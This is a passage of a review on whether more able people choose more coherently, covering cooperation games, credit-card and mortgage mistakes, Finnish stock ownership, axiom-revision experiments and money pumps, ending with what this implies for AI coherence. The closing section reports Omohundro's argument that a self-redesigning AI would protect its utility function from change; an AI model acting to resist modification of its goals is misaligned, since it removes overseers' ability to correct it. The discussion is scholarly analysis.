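| Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger | 51% | 53% | 64% | 79% |

The gap in action errors is large enough to matter. If errors are independent, two players who each have an action error rate of 2.4 percent have an 82 percent chance of getting through four rounds without an error, compared with 49 percent if their error rate is 8.5 percent.

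Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistent people cooperate more because they make fewer action errors, while intelligent people do so because they make fewer transition errors. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The researchers report no test of whether Raven's scores predicted either kind of error in Nottingham. They take the claim about intelligence from the Heidelberg experiment, which did not measure the consistency of budget choices. They describe the correlation between consistency and intelligence as mild without giving a figure, and their main comparisons of cooperation don't control for Raven's scores. Some of the most consistent players' advantage may therefore come from intelligence.

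The most consistent quarter of participants made fewer transition errors as well as fewer action errors. In the first half, they made about a third fewer of each. In the second half, they made about 70 percent fewer action errors and half as many transition errors. However, the link between consistency and action errors is better established. In an analysis that allowed for members of the same group influencing one another, the first-half gap was 5.4 percentage points (standard error 2.3) for action errors but only 0.7 points (standard error 0.9) for transition errors.

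The estimated error rates may also be partly a result of cooperation. If everyone in a group cooperates in every round, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and always cooperating all fit their choices perfectly, so nobody appears to make errors. A player who experiments or changes her mind mid-block appears to make several, even if she meant every choice. Groups that learn to cooperate for reasons unrelated to carefulness would therefore also look more careful.

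## Cognitive ability and mistakes in household finance

Financial records can show whether ability also helps people manage their own money outside the laboratory. They may also help explain why Dutch households with more consistent financial managers were wealthier. But records are harder to interpret than experiments, because researchers don't know what each person wanted, expected or could afford. Keeping all of one's savings in cash may be unusual, for example, but it may not be a mistake for someone who dislikes risk, distrusts banks or needs the money next month.

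Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for dominated choices, which are worse than an available alternative whatever a person's attitude to risk or waiting. Few financial decisions are that clear. *Cognitive Ability and Financial Capability*, an analysis of American survey data, reports that 12 percent of people with low cognitive ability had used a credit card to borrow cash, compared with 2 percent of the others. Borrowing this way is expensive, but it may be the best option for someone who can't otherwise pay the rent.

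### Paying with the wrong credit card

Agarwal and Mazumder (2013), in *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making*, studied two mistakes that are much harder to excuse. They matched the test scores of Americans serving in the military in 1993 with a large financial institution's records from 2000 to 2002. The scores came from the armed forces' entrance test, which combines two maths tests with two verbal ones.

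For the first mistake, they followed 480 people who had moved their whole credit card debt to a new card. The new card charged a low rate on the transferred debt for six to nine months, but a high rate on purchases. The bank put each payment towards the low-rate debt first, so a purchase on the new card kept accruing interest even if the customer paid its full price at the end of the month. The same purchase on the old card, which no longer had any debt, would have accrued no interest.

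Suppose someone has transferred a $2,000 balance to a new card that charges 2 percent on the transferred debt and 18 percent on purchases. She then makes a $300 purchase that she can repay at the end of the month. If she uses the old card, she pays off the $300 and still owes $2,000 at 2 percent. If she uses the new card, her payment reduces the transferred debt instead, so she owes $1,700 at 2 percent and $300 at 18 percent. Her total debt is the same, but she pays an extra $4 a month in interest.

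About a third of the customers used only the old card from the start, and another third switched to it within six months. The rest, slightly more than a third, never did. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the military test were 24 percentage points more likely to find the best strategy. About two-thirds of this difference came from people who never made the mistake, and the rest from people who made it and then stopped.

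Without controls, test scores accounted for 26 percent of the variation in who found the strategy. This implies a correlation of about 0.51, far stronger than the link between the CRT and consistency in the Dutch budget experiment. Age is unlikely to explain much of the correlation. Middle-aged people tend to borrow more cheaply, but most of the customers were in their thirties.

These customers probably hadn't noticed how the bank was using their payments. Some may have preferred to carry one card and thought a few dollars a month a fair price for that, but it is hard to see why this convenience would appeal mainly to people with low test scores. Someone who wrongly believes that her payment clears her purchases is acting sensibly given that belief, and her preferences may be coherent. In a budget experiment everyone sees the prices, but these customers had to work them out from their monthly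 statements. Ability may therefore have helped them discover what their choices cost, rather than rank the options more consistently. Since 2009, American law has removed much of the trap by making card issuers put any payment above the minimum towards the debt with the highest interest rate first.

### Accepting an overpriced home loan

The second mistake concerns 1,393 people who borrowed against their homes. The interest rate depended on whether their borrowing was less than 80 percent of the home's value, 80 to 90 percent, or more. Borrowers estimated the value, and the lender then made its own estimate. If the two estimates put the loan in different rate bands, the loan officer could charge more than a borrower with an accurate estimate would have paid.

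The borrowers saw the full price list and their own rate before agreeing to the loan. They could decline it for free and apply again with a better estimate. Even so, 14 percent accepted a loan after such a mismatch. The mismatch raised their interest rate by an average of 2.69 percentage points, enough to add about $3,800 to the cost of a five-year, $50,000 loan.

A test score one standard deviation higher reduced the probability of this mistake by 10 to 11 percentage points. The implied correlation is about −0.25, weaker than for the credit cards. Correlations tend to be weaker for rarer mistakes, but ability may also have mattered less because the lender had already told borrowers what they needed to know.

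Some borrowers may have knowingly overpaid because they needed the money quickly, for example to fix a leaking roof, and didn't want to start again with another lender. Borrowers who made the mistake earned about $20,000 less than the others, so some of them may have been short of cash. But the link between ability and the mistake hardly changed when Agarwal and Mazumder controlled for income, debts and credit scores. The lender also did not seem to be charging people with low test scores more for being riskier customers, since test scores had no relation to the interest rate among borrowers who avoided the mistake.

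### Which abilities matter, and for whom

The maths tests account for nearly all of these results. With full controls, scoring one standard deviation higher on either maths test made people about 13 percentage points more likely to find the best credit card strategy. The same increase on either verbal test made a difference of about one point or less, which was not statistically significant. For the home loans, it reduced mistakes by about five points for each maths test and about three for vocabulary.

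People who are good with numbers might make fewer financial mistakes because they understand interest better, as laboratory studies of numeracy would suggest. Agarwal and Mazumder also consider patience as an explanation, since people with higher maths scores were more patient in another American survey. A patient borrower may be more willing to turn down a bad loan and apply again.

In data on older Americans, mathematical ability predicted financial success but not whether people failed to take their medication, which other cognitive abilities did predict. If a single skill of rational choice protected people from every kind of mistake, the same abilities should have predicted both outcomes.

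High scorers almost never made lasting mistakes in these data. Everyone above the 70th percentile on the military test eventually used the right card, and nobody above the 69th accepted an overpriced home loan. Judging by the share of people in each score band, these groups included about 170 card customers and 400 home borrowers. With no mistakes in groups that size, the true mistake rates were probably below 2 percent for the cards and 1 percent for the loans. Such a sharp cut-off is unusual in research on ability, and it would be more convincing if it also appeared in another lender's records.

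### Defaulting on a mortgage

Larger financial failures are harder to classify as mistakes. In *Numerical ability predicts mortgage default*, Gerardi, Goette and Meier (2013) surveyed Americans who had taken out subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) in 2006 and 2007. The borrowers' payment histories showed that those who were worse at basic calculations defaulted more often. This link remained after the researchers controlled for a broad set of social and demographic differences, and other cognitive abilities did not explain it.

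The Christian Science Monitor's *Do the financially literate have fewer foreclosures?* (2010) gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Lenders started about two-thirds fewer foreclosures against the borrowers with the highest numerical ability than against those with the lowest. On a broader index of financial literacy, about 20 percent of the bottom quarter went through foreclosure, compared with 5 percent of the top quarter. A borrower may default because she lost her job, fell ill or owes more than the house is worth, so default is not a dominated choice.

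Gerardi and colleagues found no evidence that people with poor numerical skills defaulted because they had signed up for worse mortgages, and attribute the defaults to behaviour unrelated to the choice of mortgage. Less numerate borrowers may have budgeted badly after they moved in. They may also have had less secure jobs or fewer relatives who could lend them money, differences that the study's controls for social background might miss.

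### Staying out of the stock market

The largest study of ability and household finance, *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009), covers 158,044 men in and around Helsinki. It compares their scores on the Finnish military's 120-question test of maths, verbal ability and logic, usually taken at 19 or 20, with their tax returns and the official share register for 2000. Stocks were owned by 8 percent of the men in the lowest of the military's nine score bands and 41 percent of those in the highest. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, gives 10 and 47 percent in its 2012 summary of the published version, also titled *IQ and Stock Market Participation*.

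Under expected utility theory, owning no stocks at all looks like a mistake, however cautious a person is. Suppose someone with wealth *W* moves a small amount *x* from a safe account into stocks, which earn an uncertain extra return *R*. Her expected utility is then the average of *u(W + xR)*. Starting from *x* = 0, the gain from the first euro is:

*u′(W)* × average of *R*

If stocks earn more on average than a safe account, a saver can expect to gain by moving a little money into them. Risk matters only as the amount grows, so she should own at least a few stocks.

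The argument leaves out the effort of opening an account and learning how to invest. Men in the lowest band had an average taxable net worth of €3,627, so for many of them the gain may not have been worth that effort. But this doesn't explain the gap among the wealthiest tenth of the men, where those in the lowest band were still about 23 percentage points less likely to own stocks than those in the highest.

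A greater taste for risk among men with higher test scores is not a good explanation either. It should have led them to put a larger share of their wealth into stocks, but among men who owned stocks, that share was unrelated to test scores.

CFA Institute's summary suggests that low scorers may be right to stay out of stocks because they invest worse. At the same level of risk, men in the lowest band earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less than men in the highest. That gap would make stocks somewhat less attractive, but it would not cancel an advantage of several points a year over safe savings.

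About 59 percent of the men in the highest band owned no stocks either, so if staying out of the stock market is a mistake, very able people often make it. Some of these men held mutual funds, which the share register doesn't include, and many were still young.

### Schooling and family background

The men took the test years before most of them invested, so investing can't have raised their scores. Abler men might still have owned stocks more often only because they were richer, better educated or from different families. Grinblatt and colleagues controlled for wealth, education, income and other characteristics together, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the ownership gap between the highest and lowest ability bands and left a gap of 17.6 percentage points.

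However, they had no record of each man's own schooling, so they used the average education of people of about the same age in his postcode area. On this measure, the estimated share with a university degree rises only from 15 percent in the lowest band to 20 percent in the highest, which must greatly understate the real difference. Some of the remaining gap could therefore be due to education. The records also don't show who had a financial adviser.

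To test the role of family background, Grinblatt and colleagues used old addresses to identify 1,997 pairs of brothers. The brother with the higher score was not significantly more likely to own stocks, but he was significantly more likely to have bought some between 1995 and 2002. The researchers suggest that parents had given shares to both sons, which would make brothers' holdings similar even if their abilities differed. This is plausible, but they seem to have examined purchases because they found no significant difference in ownership, so the evidence is weaker than a planned test would provide.

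In another of their comparisons, a brother's ability score predicted a man's stock ownership slightly better than the man's own score did, with a coefficient of 0.105 compared with 0.097. Brothers' scores correlated at only 0.40, so if only a man's own ability mattered, his brother's score should have predicted his ownership about half as well as his own score did. Something that brothers share, such as parents who talk about investing, probably explains much of the link between ability and stock ownership.

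*IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2011) nevertheless states in its published abstract that the influence of IQ does not come from omitted family variables. The results on purchases support the claim that a man's own ability has some effect, but not that it explains the whole gap between high and low scorers.

### Choosing stocks and selling them

Research by Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, among others, shows that private investors own stock in too few companies, trade too much and sometimes enter the wrong ticker symbol. Holding only a few stocks comes close to a dominated choice, because it adds risk without raising the average return. Finnish men with higher cognitive ability scores owned stock in more companies and were more likely to hold a mutual fund. According to CFA Institute, the variance of a man's returns was 3.5 percent higher with each lower score band.

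In *IQ and Stock Market Trading* (2011), Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa also compared returns from 1995 to 2002. Men in the highest IQ band earned 14.8 percent a year on average, 2.2 points more than men with below-average scores, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference grew to 4.9 points when the researchers accounted for when people were in the market. Below-average scorers had bought technology stocks in large numbers around the peak in 2000.

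These returns are weak evidence about coherence, since a person can have well-ordered preferences and still forecast prices badly. In an earlier paper, *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (2009), Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa found that the top scorers' advantage came from picking stocks that soon rose, and that it faded within about a month of purchase. This pattern suggests better information or judgement about companies.

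The disposition effect, the tendency to sell stocks that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, is a more revealing test. Finland let investors deduct losses from their taxable gains without limit, which gave them a good reason to sell losers first. Suppose a man wants to sell one of two stocks and would be equally likely to choose either, except that one has fallen by more than 30 percent since he bought it. From about 1.2 million decisions to sell or hold, Grinblatt and colleagues estimate that he would sell the loser 20 percent of the time if he were in the lowest ability band and 29 percent of the time if he were in the highest.

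Some investors may have kept a losing stock because they expected it to recover, so keeping it is not a strictly dominated choice. High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to sell stocks with large losses in December, when the tax year was ending. But the bias, measured against an even chance of selling either stock, was only about 30 percent smaller in the highest-scoring band than in the lowest.

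## Whether people correct their own inconsistencies when shown them

In a laboratory, researchers can show people that their choices conflict and let them choose again. A choice that someone then withdraws was probably a mistake, but a person who understands the conflict and keeps both choices may have a considered preference that the theory doesn't allow. Trading records cannot show whether an investor who kept his losing stocks would call that a mistake if someone pointed it out.

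### Savage and Allais

In Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais put his problem to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage gave the usual answers, taking the sure prize in the first problem and the smaller chance of the larger prize in the second. This pair of answers violated the sure-thing principle in his own theory, a close relative of the independence axiom, which holds that a choice should not depend on events in which both options pay the same.

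Savage later wrote out Allais's gambles as 100 numbered tickets and saw that both problems came down to the same choice on eleven of them. On those tickets he preferred the smaller prize for certain, so he changed his answer to the second problem. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him as saying he had "corrected an error".

Allais stood by his answers. He thought it reasonable to value certainty for its own sake, and only the first problem includes a certain outcome. But Savage was defending his own theory and Allais was criticizing it, so their judgments are weak evidence of what other people would think.

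### Arguing with people about their choices

MacCrimmon (1968) talked people through their violations of several axioms and then let them change their choices. They often did, but they were talking to someone who knew the textbook answer. Moskowitz (1974) gave people arguments both for and against the independence axiom, which made it harder to guess what the researcher wanted.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) had people who violated Savage's independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and people who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. Few changed their minds, and the classic violation remained the most common pattern. However, only 29 people took part, and the prizes were hypothetical.

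Researchers in Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had violated the sure-thing principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. A larger share of people switched after reading Savage's argument, but the number who violated the principle only changed from 60 to 61.

The kind of violation did change. At first, people violated the principle about equally often in both directions. After they read the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations were the classic one, which Allais defended. Most people who had made the reverse violation, which they had seen no argument for, gave it up. Some of the switching probably had nothing to do with the arguments, because people often answer such problems differently the second time. But random switching would not have produced so many violations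 in the same direction.

### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people what they thought of the axioms before showing them any conflict. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. They could have the rule applied to their decisions or make the choices themselves. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A if the choice between A and C counted for payment.

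Between 82 and 90 percent of participants adopted each axiom. To check that they were not agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". On average, only 11 percent adopted these opposites.

The participants then chose among lotteries from earlier studies that had found many violations. People who had adopted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

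Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table omits the few cases in which they did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
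| Keep the same choice when an unchosen option is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep the same choice when a part that both gambles share is replaced | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Avoid dominated lotteries | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

People corrected their choices more than three times as often as they gave up an axiom. They hardly ever gave up transitivity to keep their choices.

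The last axiom in the list shows why leaving a conflict alone is poor evidence of a considered preference. Participants left about half of their dominated choices in place, and it is hard to believe that many wanted a worse chance of winning money. They may not have understood the conflict, since this axiom was one of three involving mixtures of lotteries. They may also have been tired, since in a version of the experiment where people paid $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

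### Whether people revise to please the experimenter

Participants may also change their choices because a rule on the screen looks like the right answer. If so, they should also change them to fit absurd rules that say the opposite of the axioms. When people in the Ohio experiment settled a conflict with a real axiom, they changed their lottery choices 79 percent of the time and otherwise gave up the axiom. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices only 36 percent of the time.

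In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. They found that people were significantly more willing to revise for the real rule than for its opposite on only two axioms, transitivity and the one about removing an unchosen option. They then tested the second axiom on 451 new participants and found the same result, with a smaller effect.

For some of the other axioms, too few people adopted the opposite rule to settle the matter. The opposite of the axiom about repeated questions, for example, produced only seven conflicts. For independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a larger online experiment with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of 471 conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent of 216. So people who give up an Allais-type choice in this kind of experiment may just be following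 whatever rule they see. But the online participants adopted independence three times as often as its opposite, which suggests that they found it more appealing in the abstract.

Researchers can avoid this problem by not mentioning a rule, since participants who haven't been told what consistency requires can't be trying to obey. Breig and Feldman showed people their earlier choices from risky budgets and let them revise. The revised choices were more consistent, although Nitsch and colleagues found no such gain in their trial. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who doesn't know about the conflict has no more information the second time, so her later choice is not clearly a better guide to what she wants.

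In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) described the same hypothetical retirement investments to 596 Cornell students in different ways. They pointed out where a student's answers conflicted and let the student reconsider, without stating the axiom. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better. The exception involved comparison with a counterfactual reference point, a situation that might have arisen but had not.

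### Violations that people stand by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design favoured the axioms. The absurd rules may have made the axioms look better by comparison, and the lotteries gave participants no apparent reason to break them. Herweg and colleagues therefore dropped the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and used lotteries that could cause regret. One pair was as follows.

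| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first is dominant. Someone who dreads missing out may still choose the second, because in the last column it pays €30 and the first pays nothing.

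The researchers tested 237 people in Bonn on four axioms and then showed them all their relevant choices again, including those that violated no axiom. At the start, an average of 61 percent of people adopted each axiom. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the axiom. Of the violations in these two groups, 70 percent were intentional.

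That figure probably overstates how many people had considered the matter. A person had to change something to count as making a mistake, but someone who declined an axiom at the start and then clicked through the revision screens counted as violating it on purpose. People changed their minds about the axiom between the beginning and the end in only 29 percent of the intentional cases. Some people may also have declined a choice assistant only because they like to make their own decisions.

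Counting only people who had adopted the axiom at the start reduced the intentional share from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 percent for dominance. This restriction has the opposite fault, because it leaves out people who had rejected the axiom all along. The true shares may lie in between.

Another 112 people saw the same lotteries with each one's prizes listed from smallest to largest, and none chose a dominated lottery. The list made dominance easy to see, but it also removed the reason for regret by hiding what the other lottery would have paid. Most of the clear transitivity violations were still intentional, so a wish to avoid regret cannot be the only reason people stood by them.

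### Whether understanding leads to acceptance

Slovic and Tversky suggested that people who understand a principle of choice better should be more inclined to follow it. Stanovich and West (1999) tested this in two ways. They checked whether more able and more reflective students gave the standard answers more often, and they showed students arguments for and against those answers to see which way they changed their minds.

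On several problems, both tests favoured the standard answer, but this pattern did not hold for the AIDS problem and some others of its kind. Anyone can check the answer to the AIDS problem by counting cases, so the failure is better evidence that the rule is hard to grasp than that it is wrong.

Independence is a better test, because informed people disagree about it. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment also answered ten CRT-style problems. Their scores did not predict who adopted the axiom once the researchers controlled for how well people understood the instructions. When participants broke the axiom after adopting it, those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 percent of cases and gave up the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent of cases and gave up the axiom in 30 percent.

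More reflective people were therefore no more willing to bring their choices into line with the independence axiom. Low scorers may have deferred to the axiom, although scores did not predict how people responded to its opposite. People who gave up the axiom took 41 seconds to make their first click, compared with 28 seconds for those who changed their choices. They may have been thinking harder or been confused.

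### Whether incoherence costs anything

Even if people would rather be coherent, their inconsistencies may do them little harm. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that people who violate coherence are worse off for it and found little. They see no reason to treat coherence as a general standard of good decisions.

The traditional reply is the money pump. The simple version, in which a person trades in a circle and pays to get back what she started with, works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can see that trading B for A will lead her to pay for C, she can stop at B. But another series of offers catches her even if she looks ahead:

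1. She can take A for a cent, or go on.
2. She can take B for nothing, or go on.
3. She can take either C or A for nothing.

At the last step she would take C. At the second step, going on therefore means getting C, so she would take B. At the first step, going on means getting B, so she pays a cent for A. She could have had A for nothing by going on to the end.

This shows that her preferences are irrational only if she really has the cycle and each preference is strong enough to be worth a cent. If her choices are random errors, a trader can't count on them to come in the right order. Few people seem to meet both conditions. Nobody in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment repeated the same cycle in every round, and participants in Ohio corrected most of their violations of transitivity when they saw them.

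Her preference between two options must also stay the same when a third is available, but regret can change it. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn decides what each of three gambles pays.

| Gamble | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | €20 | €30 |
| B | €20 | €30 | €10 |
| C | €30 | €10 | €20 |

Someone who minds one large regret more than two small ones will prefer A to B, because choosing B could leave her €20 worse off than choosing A, while choosing A could leave her at most €10 worse off than choosing B. For the same reason she prefers B to C, and C to A. All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same odds, so her cycle violates what *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls the reduction principle, that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter. But if she compares each gamble with whichever of the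 other two turns out better, all three carry the same risk of regret and she has no reason to pay for A, so a money pump works on her only if she forgets about the third gamble.

The argument also assumes that she can't commit herself to a plan. If she could, she would go on to the end and take A, although by then she would prefer C. Gustafsson rejects this solution, and it does require her to act against her preference at the last step.

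A similar money pump may work on people who make the Allais choices. Suppose one of them holds gamble C, which pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, and pays a cent to swap it for D, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. If she then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, she may pay another cent to swap back to the certain million. She would have been better off keeping C, whichever ticket won. This argument assumes that she will ignore the other 89 tickets once she knows the winner is among the first eleven. A defender of Allais can reject that assumption because he thinks those tickets matter.

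The money pump is a better argument for transitivity than for independence, but it doesn't predict that anyone will lose money in either case. For that to happen, a trader would have to know a person's preferences and make the right offers, and the person would have to learn nothing from her losses. Arkes and colleagues' evidence shows that such exploitation is rare, but this doesn't refute the argument, which is about what a person's preferences would commit her to if it happened.

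The best evidence that incoherence costs people money is that more consistent Dutch households tend to be wealthier, but this doesn't show which causes which. The easiest losses to document come from dominated choices, such as paying with the wrong credit card, and others can profit from these choices without running a money pump.

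## What the human evidence implies for coherence in more capable machines

If abler people make more coherent choices, one might expect AI systems to become more coherent as they become more capable. This inference needs four premises:

1. Abler humans choose more consistently.
2. Their ability causes this.
3. The trend continues beyond the human range of ability.
4. It carries over from humans to machines.

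### How far the human evidence goes

People with higher cognitive ability choose somewhat more consistently, but the link is weak and depends on the test. Among Dutch adults, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) correlated at only about 0.26, even after correction for measurement error. Ability has no clear link with obeying the independence axiom, and the evidence on present bias is limited. Higher-ability students were less affected by framing mainly when they saw both versions of a problem.

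The evidence that ability causes consistency is weaker still. Time pressure made choices noisier, but remembering eight digits did not make students' budget choices less consistent, and the results on schooling were mixed. These experiments changed how much time, attention or knowledge people had, and none raised intelligence while holding everything else constant.

Suppose ability does cause consistency, and the Dutch trend is a straight line. A CRT score one standard deviation higher then raises the CCEI by about 0.193 × 0.13, or 0.025. The average CCEI was 0.881, so the line reaches a perfect score at:

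(1 − 0.881) ÷ 0.025 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations above the mean

Only about one person in a million is that far above average, so the data cannot show whether the line continues to that point. It may level off much sooner, as consistency seemed to do by age eleven among the children in Oregon. A perfect score also takes far less ability than the line suggests, since a program a few lines long could get one by always splitting the points evenly.

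Human participants also share the same kind of brain, an upbringing among other people, and years of buying things and living with the results. A correlation among them shows how consistency varies with fairly small differences in ability when all of this stays the same. If more able people are more consistent because they learn more from shopping, greater ability may not have the same effect on a machine that has never shopped.

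A machine can also be coherent for reasons unrelated to ability. A simple chess program gives every position a fixed score and picks the move that leads to the highest score, so its ranking of positions is complete and transitive even if it plays badly.

Finally, most of the human evidence comes from small choices that people made in one sitting, whereas the main worry about AI is that a system might pursue one goal for years and in many situations. Someone can divide 25 budgets with perfect consistency and still abandon every long-term plan she makes. Among the Chinese shoppers, consistency in the laboratory hardly predicted consistency in the supermarket over two years, so laboratory consistency is a poor guide to consistency over a lifetime.

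### Whether capable agents must be coherent

Some researchers expect capable agents to be coherent whatever the human data show. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system able to redesign itself would have a reason to remove conflicts among its preferences, since these would waste resources that it could use for almost any goal. He also expected such a system to protect its utility function from change.

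Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where one of his examples is a hospital deciding which treatments to fund. Suppose it pays $1 million to save one patient but refuses to pay $100,000 each to save ten others. It could save nine more lives for the same money. To save as many lives as it can, the hospital has to act as if it had a single price for a life.

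Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent with incoherent preferences will do worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers agents that satisfy their axioms. The claim that agents that violate the axioms will do worse rests instead on money pump arguments, which require further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

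Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but cannot rank B against either. It has no objection to swapping A for B, or B for A−, so it could end up with A− when it might have kept A. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so once it has given up A, it refuses A−. The agent never has to act against a preference to follow this rule, because it does not prefer A− to B, whereas someone with cyclic preferences who commits to a plan does have to act against one.

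One reply is that an agent following this rule comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. After swapping A for B, it treats B as better than A−. But its later choices depend on which offers came first, so nobody could predict them from a utility function over A, A− and B alone.

John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a stronger reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a swap. Suppose one swap would help the first member a lot and hurt the second a little, and another would do the reverse. If either swap might be offered, both members can expect to gain by agreeing in advance to allow both. An agent that makes enough of these agreements will fill the gaps in its ranking. This gives a capable agent a reason to complete its preferences, but does not show that training will produce an agent that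 acts on that reason.

Coherence may also predict very little about behaviour. Rohin Shah observed in 2018 that any series of actions maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that series and 0 to every other, so even a robot that only twitches counts as coherent. The argument that incoherent agents waste resources therefore has to assume that the agent wants something it can end up with less of, such as money or lives saved.

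With that assumption, the argument is plausible for the kinds of waste that training or competition penalises. People get by with somewhat inconsistent preferences because the inconsistency rarely does them much harm. A developer who trains an AI system to finish long projects will select against systems that keep undoing their own work, but may do nothing about inconsistencies that don't affect the result.

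### Why a more complex mind may be less consistent

Studies have found that animals' choices largely satisfy the axioms of rational choice, which humans often violate. In *Why humans are (sometimes) less rational than other animals* (2013), Stanovich argues that this is because the axioms are easier for a simpler mind to follow.

Humans take more of the context into account than other animals do, which can make their choices look inconsistent. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest politely takes nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. If the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", his preference has reversed. If one option is described as "the last apple", his choices no longer conflict. An animal that didn't care about politeness would take an apple both times, and its choices would be consistent under either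 description.

Humans also care about what their choices symbolise, and they have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. His choices may go back and forth depending on which desire is stronger at the moment. This is a better example of incoherence than the polite guest, because describing the options more fully does not remove the conflict.

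If Stanovich is right, consistency could fall from simpler species to more complex ones and still rise with ability among humans, who all have this complexity. Machines might follow either pattern. However, animal experiments usually involve food and other simple rewards, while many human inconsistencies appear in hypothetical gambles over large sums. Some of the difference between species may therefore be due to differences in the tests.

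### The hot mess theory

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it by surveying scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

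The coherence group judged how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Simple behaviour is also easy to explain by a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their actions.

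The result for organisations has another possible explanation. The volunteer who listed them probably thought of well-known ones, and an organisation may become well known by being either clever or single-minded. Those that are neither would be missing from the list, which would create a negative correlation even if the two traits were unrelated.

Raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. If they were right, coherence depends on the kind of system as well as its ability, which makes it even harder to predict machines' coherence from human evidence. A more capable system can still be more effective despite being less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that the system applies coherently. If capability doubles while that share falls by a quarter, effectiveness rises by half.

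### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as:

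variance ÷ (squared bias + variance)

Two imaginary systems show what this means.

| System | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| More accurate | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The more accurate system has an eighth of the other's error, and its answers scatter less. Its error-incoherence is still more than twice as high because its bias is much smaller.

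In summer 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but this trend was noisy.

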